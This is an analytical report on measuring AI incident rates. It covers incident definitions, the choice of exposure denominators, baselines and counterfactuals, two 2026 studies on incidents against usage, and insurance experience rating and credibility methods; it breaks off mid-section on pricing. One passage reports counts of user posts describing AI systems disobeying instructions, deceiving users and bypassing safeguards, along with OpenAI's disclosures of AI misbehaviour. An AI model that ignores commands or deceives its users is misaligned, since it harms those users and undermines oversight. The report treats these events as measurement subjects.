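# Baselines and counterfactuals for measuring reductions in AI incident rates

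## Counts, rates and baselines

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a delivery robot might crash into a bus shelter, or a caller might use a cloned voice to convince a mother that her daughter has been kidnapped and get her to pay a ransom. Several organisations record such events, and companies, insurers and regulators use figures like these to judge whether AI is getting safer. Saying that incidents have fallen means comparing the number that occurred with the number one would have expected. The number that occurred is hard to get, but most of the disagreement about falling incident rates is about how to construct the expected number.

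### What counts as an incident

The definition above shortens one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four harms that qualify: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may lead to the harm directly or indirectly. The definition is broad enough to count psychological harm as harm to health, financial loss as harm to property, and deliberate misuse as use. A developer who trains a model on copyrighted work without permission can cause an incident before anyone deploys the model. Deaths and other grave harms make an incident "serious", and an incident that may exceed a community's capacity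 to cope is a "disaster".

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards" rather than incidents, with a hazard meaning anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. That category is much broader than near misses. The hazards dated 2 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public tracker, include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks, although neither case involved a near miss.

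The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by volunteers and a small staff, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. In an early AI Incident Database classification of 100 entries, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts both harms and near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

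The choice of definition can determine whether the incident count falls. If banks train their staff to spot voice-cloning scams, and tellers begin to stop transfers before the money moves, incidents fall under the OECD definition but stay the same under the database's, because an interrupted scam is still a near-harm event.

### From a count to a rate

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations, agent tasks or miles driven. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure over a stated period. Aviation is the usual model. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air fatalities since 1970, adjusted for the number of miles passengers fly.

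Without exposure, a count supports almost no conclusion. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives the standard case. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, or people may be reporting more, or detection may have improved, or deployment may simply have doubled. One can sort these explanations with a single identity:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting share**

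The harm rate is the number of real incidents per unit of exposure, and the reporting share is the fraction of real incidents that somebody detects and records. The identity is true by definition if all its terms cover the same kind of event and every record is a genuine incident, entered once.

Here is an invented AI service over two years.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
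| Harms per million uses | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Reporting share | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The number of records tripled, the risk of harm per use halved, and the number of people harmed doubled. A journalist, the company and a public health official could each truthfully report any one of these changes.

An outsider typically sees only the number of records (the bottom row), and sometimes the number of uses (the top row). Dividing records by uses gives 2 records per million uses in year one and 1.5 in year two, a fall of 25%. The harm rate actually fell by 50%, but better reporting hid half of the improvement. The error can easily go the other way. If the reporting share had dropped to 5%, the 400 harms in year two would have produced 20 records, the same number as in year one, even though harm had doubled. Records per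 use measure only the product of the harm rate and the reporting share. Separating the two requires independent evidence about reporting, which changes with press interest, detection tools and the law.

### What the public counts contain

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, draws on both public trackers. It reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. For the OECD monitor, excluding hazards, it reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The OECD monitor recorded more incidents in that one month than the database did in all of 2025, largely because the two collect cases differently.

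People submit news stories, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each describes a new incident. The test is roughly whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Several documents can be attached to one incident, and a later lawsuit over the same event does not count as a second. Stanford HAI judges the resulting records to be of higher quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous events. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so the yearly total must depend to a fair degree on how much time he spends on the work.

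The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then from the individual articles, and the most common label is used. A further step merges events that look alike. The system gathers articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a story that the press returns to a month later may be counted twice. The OECD has used this method since November 2024. It used older machine-learning techniques before that and has been re-annotating the earlier cases. Until it finishes, any trend line across that date combines counts produced by two different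 methods.

Newer figures show why a raw count is weak evidence of how often incidents occur. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new database entries from November 2025 through January 2026 and 148 from May through July 2026, a 37% increase. But many of those 148 concern older events, and a cluster comes from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and went back through the local press. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed entry numbers up to 1697 in September, and the additions by then included a Kansas police case that a local station had covered in October 2022.

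Totals for past years also change. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews counted 346 database incidents for 2025, while Stanford's figure was 362. Compared with the 2024 total of 233, that is a rise of 48% using Cybernews's count and 55% using Stanford's.

The OECD monitor's running total of incidents and hazards includes old cases under revision, so it can grow faster or slower with no change in what is happening in the world. The total was about 17,048 when its newest item dated from 16 September 2026 and about 18,100 on 4 October, an increase of some 58 a day. By 2 December it had reached about 19,565, an increase of 25 a day since early October. Although the total's daily growth fell by more than half, this is not enough to conclude that AI incidents and hazards fell during the autumn.

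The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator of this rate is press coverage, so a thousand more articles about chip exports would lower it without making anyone safer. Atherton and McGregor seem right to advise researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the collection misses.

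### Choosing the denominator

Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, calls finding that measure the denominator problem. The problem is largely absent for self-driving cars, because regulators can get data on both crashes and miles driven. In hiring, nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes, though nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants. The number of companies is a poor substitute because it can hide changes in how many incidents each one has. In Stanford HAI's survey with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

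In medicine, the difficulty is choosing among several denominators. Santoro describes three. The first is every *model output*, including the risk scores and flags that no clinician looks at; a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds. The second is every *AI-assisted decision*, where the system recommends something and a clinician responds, but most electronic health records do not log these as a distinct category. The third is every *patient encounter* in which an AI system was active. This is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but it treats a visit where AI did something trivial the same as one where it drove the diagnosis.

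A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patient encounters, 3,000 assisted decisions, 200,000 model outputs and 12 adverse events in a year. Its rate is 12 per thousand encounters, 4 per thousand decisions, or 0.06 per thousand outputs. This difference of up to 200 times would be harmless if everyone used the same denominator and that denominator tracked the opportunities for harm. But if a software update doubles the system's outputs per patient by adding background scores, and the next year brings the same patients and the same 12 adverse events, the rate per output halves.

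Of the three, the assisted decision looks closest to a real opportunity for harm, because it is the point where the system can change what happens to the patient. But as Santoro points out, even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per assisted decision does not show that AI caused them. Some of those patients would have done badly under any care. Finding out how many requires a comparison with care given without AI assistance.

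### Observed against expected

The missing half of that comparison is a counterfactual: what would have happened in the same period without the safeguard, policy or system under judgement. Nobody can observe it. A baseline is the number or rate that stands in for it, and a claimed reduction is then

**reduction = 1 − observed ÷ expected**

where "expected" is the baseline, scaled to the period in question.

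Suppose the invented service, which had 400 harms in year two, introduced a new safeguard at the start of that year. If the baseline is the previous year's total, the expected number of harms is 200 and the "reduction" is −100%, a doubling. If the baseline is the previous year's rate applied to year two's 40 million uses, the expected number is 800 and the reduction is 50%. A critic might argue that most of the new users ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so the rate would have dropped to 12 per million without the safeguard. The expected number would then be 480 and the reduction 17%. Another critic might put that rate at 10 per million, which would make the expected number 400 and the reduction zero.

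Everyone in this argument accepts the count of 400, and they disagree only about the expected number. If the expected number is too high by some factor, the share of harm that appears to remain is too low by the same factor. With a baseline twice as high as it should be, a useless safeguard appears to reduce harm by 50%, and a safeguard that actually reduces harm by 50% appears to reduce it by 75%.

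Observed and expected figures also have to be the same kind of number. If only records are available, the natural comparison for year two is 60 observed against 80 expected (year one's 20, multiplied by four for growth in use), which gives a 25% reduction. Adjusting for the higher reporting share raises the expected records to 120 and gives the true reduction of 50%.

There are four main ways to set the expected number. Multiplying an earlier rate per unit of use by current use gives the number of incidents expected if only the volume of use had changed. An insurer's expected losses are the claims it predicts from a policyholder's exposure and the claims history of similar policyholders. A human baseline is the rate at which people doing the same work cause the same kind of harm. A comparison group is a set of users, sites or systems that did not receive the safeguard, and its rate over the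 same period is used to estimate the rate the others would have had without the safeguard.

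## Measuring incidents against growth in AI use

People who believe that AI is becoming safer usually accept that incidents are rising, but argue that use is rising much faster, so each use carries less risk. Their baseline is the earlier rate of incidents per use multiplied by current use. If use grows nineteenfold and incidents grow fourfold, about four-fifths of the incidents expected at the earlier rate do not happen.

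Two studies from 2026 support this argument with data. One calculates a single ratio of incidents to use for all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them), while the other examines narrowly defined harms one at a time. The studies are not fully independent, because both use the AI Incident Database and share an author, Sean McGregor, who wrote a 2021 paper presenting that database.

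### The incident-to-usage ratio

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ask what insurers would need to cover AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. They say the technology is maturing, which is good for insurers. As evidence, they cite newer models' better scores on published tests of reliability and harmlessness, and incidents growing more slowly than use. They attribute the slower growth partly to better models and partly to users learning where AI works.

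An appendix describes the search for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. It uses two indices covering 2023 to 2025 to compare how fast incidents and use are growing. It does not estimate an absolute incident rate, because the available sources measure different things.

| Series | Main distortion |
|---|---|
| **Incident index** | |
| AI Incident Database entries on generative or frontier AI | Press attention, which rises with use and fades as failures become routine |
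| OpenAI: notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own moderation actions, and child-safety reports, averaged | More spending on detection finds more violations |
| Anthropic: banned accounts and child-safety reports, averaged | The same, and no usable figure for 2023 |
| Lawsuits over frontier AI (173 in three years) | Lawyers' interest; mostly US cases |
| **Usage index** | |
| Monthly users of Google's Gemini | Shows how many people use it, but not how much |
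| Weekly users of ChatGPT | The same |
| Daily ChatGPT messages | No figure for 2023 |
| Tokens (fragments of text) that models process | Reasoning models use far more tokens per task |
| Business spending on access to models, counted twice | Leaves out models that companies run themselves |

The method divides each series by its 2023 value and then averages them, giving business spending double weight because the other four usage series mostly reflect consumers. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. If incidents were expected to grow in proportion to usage, this is a reduction of about 80%.

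Trout and colleagues then check whether this result depends on any one source. When they drop a single series, the 2025 ratio ranges from 11.2% (without ChatGPT's users) to 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database). They also drop every possible pair, which makes 45 variants in all, and the ratio falls in 44 of them. It rises only when they drop both the database and the lawsuits, which leaves just company disclosures in the incident index.

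This is decent evidence that no single series produces the fall, but 44 out of 45 is weaker than it sounds because the variants share most of their data and 15 of them don't change the incident index. Dropping series also can't reveal a bias that affects every series.

Another problem is that the appendix describes both indices as arithmetic means, but its own figures do not fit that description. Database entries grew about 2.2-fold and lawsuits about 3.0-fold. Without those two, the incident index is 145.8, which must be OpenAI's growth because Anthropic has no 2023 figure. The arithmetic mean of 2.2, 3.0 and 145.8 is about 50. Their harmonic mean (three divided by the sum of their reciprocals) is 3.77, which is the published value. Harmonic means also match the published leave-one-out results to within rounding.

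A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest values, so OpenAI's 146-fold growth barely affects it. That may be sensible, because the European disclosures did not exist in 2023, and Trout and colleagues call the 145.8 an artefact of missing data. The usage index cannot be an arithmetic mean either, because removing ChatGPT's users raises it from 19.26 to 33.58, more than dropping one value from an arithmetic mean could. The stated method would raise both indices. With incidents at 50, the ratio would fall only if the usage index were more than 2.6 times its published value. The 80% figure therefore depends on a choice of average that the appendix does not disclose.

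The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Three annual data points are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index mixes harms that happened, harms that a company prevented and harms that a plaintiff alleges. Businesses have reasons to hide their failures, so nobody knows how often AI goes wrong inside them. The appendix calls its conclusion directional rather than definitive, and notes that a falling ratio does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

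The most important caveat is that the share of incidents reported may be falling. Trout and colleagues suspect that as AI failures become ordinary, fewer of them proportionally reach the AI Incident Database, and that this outweighs the effect of rising press attention. A falling reporting share would reduce records per use even if safety had not improved. If the share had halved since 2023, the true reduction would be 61% rather than 80%. It would have to have dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level to explain the whole decline. The company disclosures probably have the opposite bias, since they grow with investment in detection and include harms that never occurred. But OpenAI's series has very little influence on the average, so it can do little to offset underreporting elsewhere.

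The analysis comes from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes it as a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. The firm gains if buyers and other insurers come to see AI as an insurable risk, but the paper argues overall that AI is becoming harder to insure, because the largest losses seem to be growing even as incidents per use decline.

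### Users, messages or dollars

The appendix also pairs individual series, and the size of the improvement varies widely between pairs. Database incidents divided by business spending on models fell to 8.7% of their starting level between 2023 and 2025, and lawsuits divided by the same spending fell to 12.1%. OpenAI's moderation actions divided by daily ChatGPT messages fell only to 87.5% between 2024 and 2025. The gap is still wide after adjusting for the shorter period, since the database incident ratio fell by an average of about 70% a year and the OpenAI ratio by 12.5%.

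These pairs differ in both their numerators and their denominators. One can isolate the denominator's effect by holding OpenAI's moderation actions fixed, at 5.1 times their 2024 level, and dividing them by different measures of use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) provides three measures other than messages. Its figures for users and web visits run from November 2024 to November 2025, so the periods match only roughly.

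| Measure of use | Growth in about a year | OpenAI moderation actions per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| Daily ChatGPT messages | 5.8-fold | Down 12.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | 4.3-fold | Up 19% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 3-fold | Up 70% |
| Visits to ChatGPT's website | 1.5-fold | Up 240% |

The rows for web visits and revenue are fairly easy to dismiss. Web visits miss people who have moved to the app, as Epoch AI points out. Trout and colleagues considered revenue and rejected it because it combines consumers with businesses and doesn't reflect how heavily people use free services. The remaining two measures, messages and users, give opposite trends in the incident rate because the average user now sends more messages.

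The right denominator depends on the harm. If the concern is that any given reply might contain dangerous advice, messages are the natural denominator because each one is a separate opportunity for harm. If the concern is people who set out to generate abusive material, the number of such people matters more, and it does not grow just because other people start using AI for everyday tasks. For a harm that builds up over a long relationship with a chatbot, dividing by messages could be badly misleading. If a person sends twice as many messages and comes to the same harm, the rate per message halves even though the person is no safer.

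Business spending is a poor match for the incidents because, as Trout and colleagues note, most incidents in their index occur among consumers, while the spending comes from companies. The 8.7% figure is the most dramatic in the appendix and probably the least informative. The OpenAI pair has the advantage that both figures come from one provider, although moderation actions measure enforcement more than harm. Trout and colleagues removed a huge one-off deletion of shared links from the 2024 figures, which worked against their thesis by making the later growth in moderation actions look larger.

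*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) states the general principle that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to make afterwards. In practice this favours narrow denominators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses autonomous miles driven in California for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it uses GitHub stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to open-source projects, to estimate how many people have the software, giving less weight to older stars. Stars are a very indirect measure of how many deepfakes are made, but they do track the software used to make them.

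Some prominent incident counts are not adjusted for how much people use AI. The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on the social network X in which users describe AI systems disobeying or deceiving them. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian news report, puts its July 2026 count at more than 300, nearly double June's. Most of the posts in 2026 came from programmers who use AI in their daily work, so the count may have risen only because they gave their agents more to do. Company disclosures may soon become harder to compare over time too. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), OpenAI now plans to disclose incidents even if they harmed nobody, so its published total could rise even if the actual number of incidents does not.

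### One harm at a time

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemiology instead of using the composite index. Epidemiologists also have to work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst therefore has to choose a denominator before looking at any trend.

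The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. The framework ranks evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with mandatory crash reports.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Experts supply a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

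Incident databases are mostly useful as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. A rate calculated from harm and exposure is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a second trend, and the two trends together place the question in one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
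| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The fifth category, Unclassifiable, covers cases where one of the trends cannot be determined from the evidence. Treating this as a legitimate finding is one of the framework's strengths, because people easily mistake a lack of data for a lack of harm.

A simulation then assigns a probability to each category. The analyst gives each of the four estimates (harm and exposure, in both periods) an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 2 and 8 million. The program repeatedly draws random values for all four quantities and classifies each draw. A draw is Unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5%. The program then lowers the total probability of the four named categories when the draws are split between rising and falling trends. For each trend, it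 calculates the gap between the share of draws that rise and the share that fall. The product of the two gaps is the total probability shared by the four named categories, and the rest goes to Unclassifiable.

### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

In the main worked example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of conversations per year in which a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when someone in the United States turns to it about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Nobody publishes that number, so they construct it from partial sources.

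They begin with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They take the 18% who live in the United States and use ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. By this estimate, weekly American chatbot users rose from about 34 million to 243 million over the same period. They assume that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, a figure that OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025. They then multiply by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responds badly, which they set at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced its default model.

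| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Average share of bad responses | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Harmful conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the case counts as Mitigating, even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gives Mitigating 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the classification does not measure the absolute scale of harm.

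The problem is in the middle row. Harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by the assumed share of bad responses, so harm per exposure is just that assumed share. The fall from 60% to 20% to 8% is therefore an assumption, not evidence that conversations became safer. If the share had been kept at 60% throughout, the result would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 and no change in harm per conversation.

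This also undermines the simulation, which draws harm and exposure independently, even though an error in the number of conversations would carry over into harm and cancel out of the rate. Drawing exposure and the share of bad responses separately, then multiplying them to get harm, would preserve that link. With the same overall uncertainty about harm, the weight on Mitigating would then be about 80%, so the published 58.6% understates how strongly the inputs imply a fall. But neither percentage is the probability that chatbots became safer, because both depend on the estimates of bad responses being centred correctly.

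Those estimates are weakly supported because they come from tests on conversations that OpenAI picked as likely to draw bad responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Mengesha and colleagues call the test conversations "challenging" but still apply the results to every relevant conversation on every major chatbot.

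Their general defence is that stable biases cancel in a comparison of two periods if the method of measurement stays the same. This is correct but limited. Suppose ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, so that the true shares are 6%, 2% and 0.8%. Harmful conversations then number 240,000 in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The estimated level was ten times too high, but the fall per conversation is the same 44%.

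The defence works only if the tests exaggerate by the same factor each time, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. Such cases leave a new model more room to improve than everyday ones do. Suppose the true shares in ordinary use were 6%, 5% and 4%. If users grew steadily through 2025, harmful conversations would have risen from 240,000 to about 610,000, and the fall per conversation would be 15%. OpenAI separately estimates a 65% reduction in bad responses in live use, which makes a real fall more likely, though the company is assessing its own product.

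The calculation assumes that all other chatbots improved in the same months as ChatGPT, whose share of traffic was shrinking. If its competitors had stayed at 60%, the overall fall would be less than a third instead of 44%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that averaging across platforms and ages may hide important differences. Most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps built to agree with them.

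The incident records provide a rough check, and they do not clearly show a fall in the rate. The matching entries in the AI Incident Database include two cases of individual people in 2024 and six in 2025, a threefold rise, which is the same as the growth in conversations. In the OECD's monitor, the number rises from one to four after duplicates and general stories are removed. Taken alone, these counts suggest a flat or rising rate, but they are far too small to establish a trend, and lawsuits drew attention to such cases in 2025.

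The framework works better when the data on harm and exposure come from separate sources. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues measure harm using the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. Companies filed 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The paper estimates that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the simulation gives "Mitigating" a probability of 91%.

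Even here, the denominator is partly guesswork. The estimate of 2025 miles comes from scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry: 49% based on miles and 68% based on crash reports. Waymo's share of crash reports equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often as everyone else's, which is part of what needs to be measured. But the crash rate fell under either estimate. A Waymo share of 68% implies about 7.5 crashes per million miles in 2025, and a share of 49% implies about 4.4, so the fall was between 20% and 55%. This is much better evidence of improvement than in the self-harm case, because the crash count could have shown the opposite.

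The three remaining worked cases are Unclassifiable. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, confirmed data breaches fell from 117 to 50 in the main source, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, no one keeps a full count of the arrests or the searches. For investment scams that use deepfakes, complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but most victims never complain and scammers do not publish how many people they approached.

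Deliberate misuse is particularly hard to measure against a usage-based baseline. For scams, the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, which can multiply while ordinary use stays flat, or the reverse. The incident-to-usage ratio divides misuse incidents by everyone's chats and subscriptions, so a surge in legitimate office work would make fraud look rarer even if the number of victims stayed the same.

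## Measuring losses against what insurers expected

A baseline built on total usage counts a recipe request and an attempted fraud as equal opportunities for harm. Insurers instead estimate expected losses separately for each policyholder, because an insurer that charged roofers and typists the same price would soon lose the typists. They then adjust each policyholder's price as its claims record builds up. Some people hope this system will reward companies for making AI safer and produce a credible measure of how much safer it has become.

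AI insurance is too new to show how the system works over time, so the best example is US workers' compensation, which employers buy to cover injuries to their staff.

### How an employer's record changes its premium

The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) gathers claims data and calculates an experience modification for each employer, which is a multiplier applied to the employer's premium. NCCI produces 1.2 million modifications a year, according to its *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020). In simplified form, the modification is the employer's actual losses divided by its expected losses. An employer whose premium would otherwise be $100,000 pays $75,000 with a modification of 0.75, and $125,000 with a modification of 1.25.

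Expected losses are payroll (the exposure) multiplied by a rate for the type of work (the class). In NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide for employers, one class has expected losses of $3.50 per $100 of payroll, so a payroll of $250,000 gives expected losses of $8,750. Premiums vary widely by class. In the guide's example of a roofing company, the premium per $100 of payroll is $63.17 for roofers and $0.75 for clerical staff.

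The full formula is more cautious than simple division. It splits every claim in two. The first $18,000 (in most states) is the primary part, which mainly reflects how often accidents happen. Anything above that is the excess part, which reflects how bad they are. Evans (2015), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the … Experience Rating Plan*, writes the modification as 1 plus two adjustments:

**primary adjustment = primary weight × (actual − expected primary losses) ÷ total expected losses**

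**excess adjustment = excess weight × (actual − expected excess losses) ÷ total expected losses**

NCCI's guide works through an example, which gives these figures:

| | Expected | Actual | Difference | Weight | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary losses | $56,172 | $68,584 | +$12,412 | 0.79 | +0.055 |
| Excess losses | $120,018 | $31,985 | −$88,033 | 0.11 | −0.055 |
| Total | $176,190 | $100,569 | −$75,621 | | 0.00 |

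This employer's losses were 43% below expectation, yet its modification is 1.00, so it gets no discount. Its primary losses were 22% higher than expected, which suggests it had too many accidents. The accidents were cheap, but the plan treats that as mostly luck. An AI company could easily have a similar year, with more failures than its peers but no expensive lawsuit.

NCCI recalculates the modification every year, generally from three years of data. A modification for January 2021 uses the policies of 2017, 2018 and 2019. It leaves out 2020 because insurers don't have to report on a policy until 18 months after it starts. The modification for January 2022 adds 2020 and drops 2017. The class rates also change with the losses of the whole class.

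Expected losses therefore rise and fall with the losses of an employer's peers. If an employer's losses are 20% below its class average and every other employer then cuts losses by 20%, the first employer's discount disappears once the class rate reflects those cuts, although its workers are as safe as before. If a whole industry halves its injuries, the average modification stays close to 1. An AI company with lower losses than expected has done better than similar companies, but AI incidents as a whole may have risen or fallen.

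NCCI checks whether its modifications predict later losses. Evans describes a test that sorts employers by modification into five equal groups and compares their losses in the later period to which the modification applied. If the modifications work, losses relative to the adjusted premium should be about the same in all five groups. If those losses are still higher in the groups with high modifications, the plan is giving too little weight to employers' own records.

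That pattern began to appear in the 2000s. The threshold between primary and excess losses had stayed at $5,000 while the average claim more than doubled, so NCCI decided to raise it to $15,000 plus inflation. A baseline for AI incidents could be tested the same way, by checking whether the companies or systems with the best records go on to have fewer incidents.

### How much of a fall to credit

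Suppose an insurer expects 20 claims from a company in a year and receives 12, or 40% fewer. If claims arrive independently at an average of 20 a year, a company that has changed nothing will have 12 or fewer in about 4% of years. Among 500 such companies, about 20 could report a reduction of at least 40% in a given year by chance.

Insurers deal with this through credibility weighting, which blends a policyholder's own record with the group average. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, give the basic formula. Here it is with expected claims as the other source of information:

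**estimate = Z × observed + (1 − Z) × expected**

Z is the weight on the policyholder's own record. A common choice is Z = n ÷ (n + K), where n is the expected number of claims and K sets how quickly Z grows with n. With n = 20 and K = 30, Z is 0.4. If the company had 12 claims, the estimate is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 20 = 16.8, so the insurer credits it with a fall of 16%.

In this simple model, K is 1 divided by the variance of companies' true claim rates, measured relative to the class average, so K is smaller when companies differ more. A K of 30 means that true rates have a standard deviation of about 18%. Few companies in such a class could have a true rate 40% below average, so luck probably explains most of the fall. If the standard deviation were 50%, K would be 4, Z would be 0.83 and the credited fall would be 33%. NCCI's formula is similar. The weight it gives to primary losses is expected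 losses divided by the sum of expected losses and a stabilising amount called ballast.

An older method starts from the number of claims that would make a record reliable enough to use alone. Mahler and Dean describe 1,082 claims as a common standard, because it gives a 90% chance that the observed number is within 5% of the true average. The weight, Z, for a smaller record is the square root of its share of that number. For 20 expected claims, Z is 0.14 and the credited fall is about 5%. The same 12 claims can count as a fall of 40%, 33%, 16% or 5%, depending on the weight.

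Nobody knows K for AI, because estimating it requires following many similar policyholders for several years. Trout and colleagues argue that AI systems differ widely even within a narrow category. For example, two voice agents that handle financial advice can carry very different risks if only one has output filters and human oversight. This variation is a reason to use a small K, which gives more weight to each company's own record, but most companies hardly have a record yet.

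### Claims that arrive late

The 12 claims may also be incomplete. Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* distinguishes claims reported so far from ultimate claims, the total after every claim has closed. Insurers often know the ultimate figure for property damage within a year or two, but they can wait many years or even decades for general liability, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property.

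If earlier years show that only 60% of claims arrive by year end, 12 reported claims imply 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total, and the fall disappears. The result is very sensitive to that percentage:

| Share reported by year end | Estimated total | Apparent change | Credited change (Z = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | −40% | −16% |
| 80% | 15 | −25% | −10% |
| 60% | 20 | None | None |
| 50% | 24 | +20% | +8% |

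An insurer has to correct for late claims before applying the credibility weighting, because weighting the uncorrected figure of 12 would credit the company with a 16% improvement that did not happen.

Dividing by the share reported is unstable when few claims have arrived, because each extra claim changes the total a lot. *Bornhuetter-Ferguson Technique*, part of the documentation for the actuarial software package chainladder, describes an alternative. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method takes the claims already reported and adds the number that the insurer originally expected to arrive late. Here that gives 12 + 8 = 20, the same answer as before. With only 9 reported claims, division would give 15, an apparent fall of 25%, while Bornhuetter-Ferguson would give 17, an apparent fall of 15%. Bornhuetter-Ferguson is steadier but slower to reflect a real improvement, because it assumes that late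 claims will match the original expectation.

AI insurers have no good source for the 60%, because it comes from how claims arrived in earlier years and they have few earlier years of data. Trout and colleagues note that many AI lawsuits settle out of court and others take months or years to resolve. Waiting for complete data would mean relying on old policies. An AI insurer that copied NCCI's schedule would base its January 2027 modifications on policies that began between April 2022 and April 2025, and the oldest of those predate ChatGPT.

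### Pricing AI without a claims history

To avoid relying on such old data, Trout and colleagues propose predicting losses largely from tests of the current system. Their formula is:

**premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

The first three terms are the expected loss:

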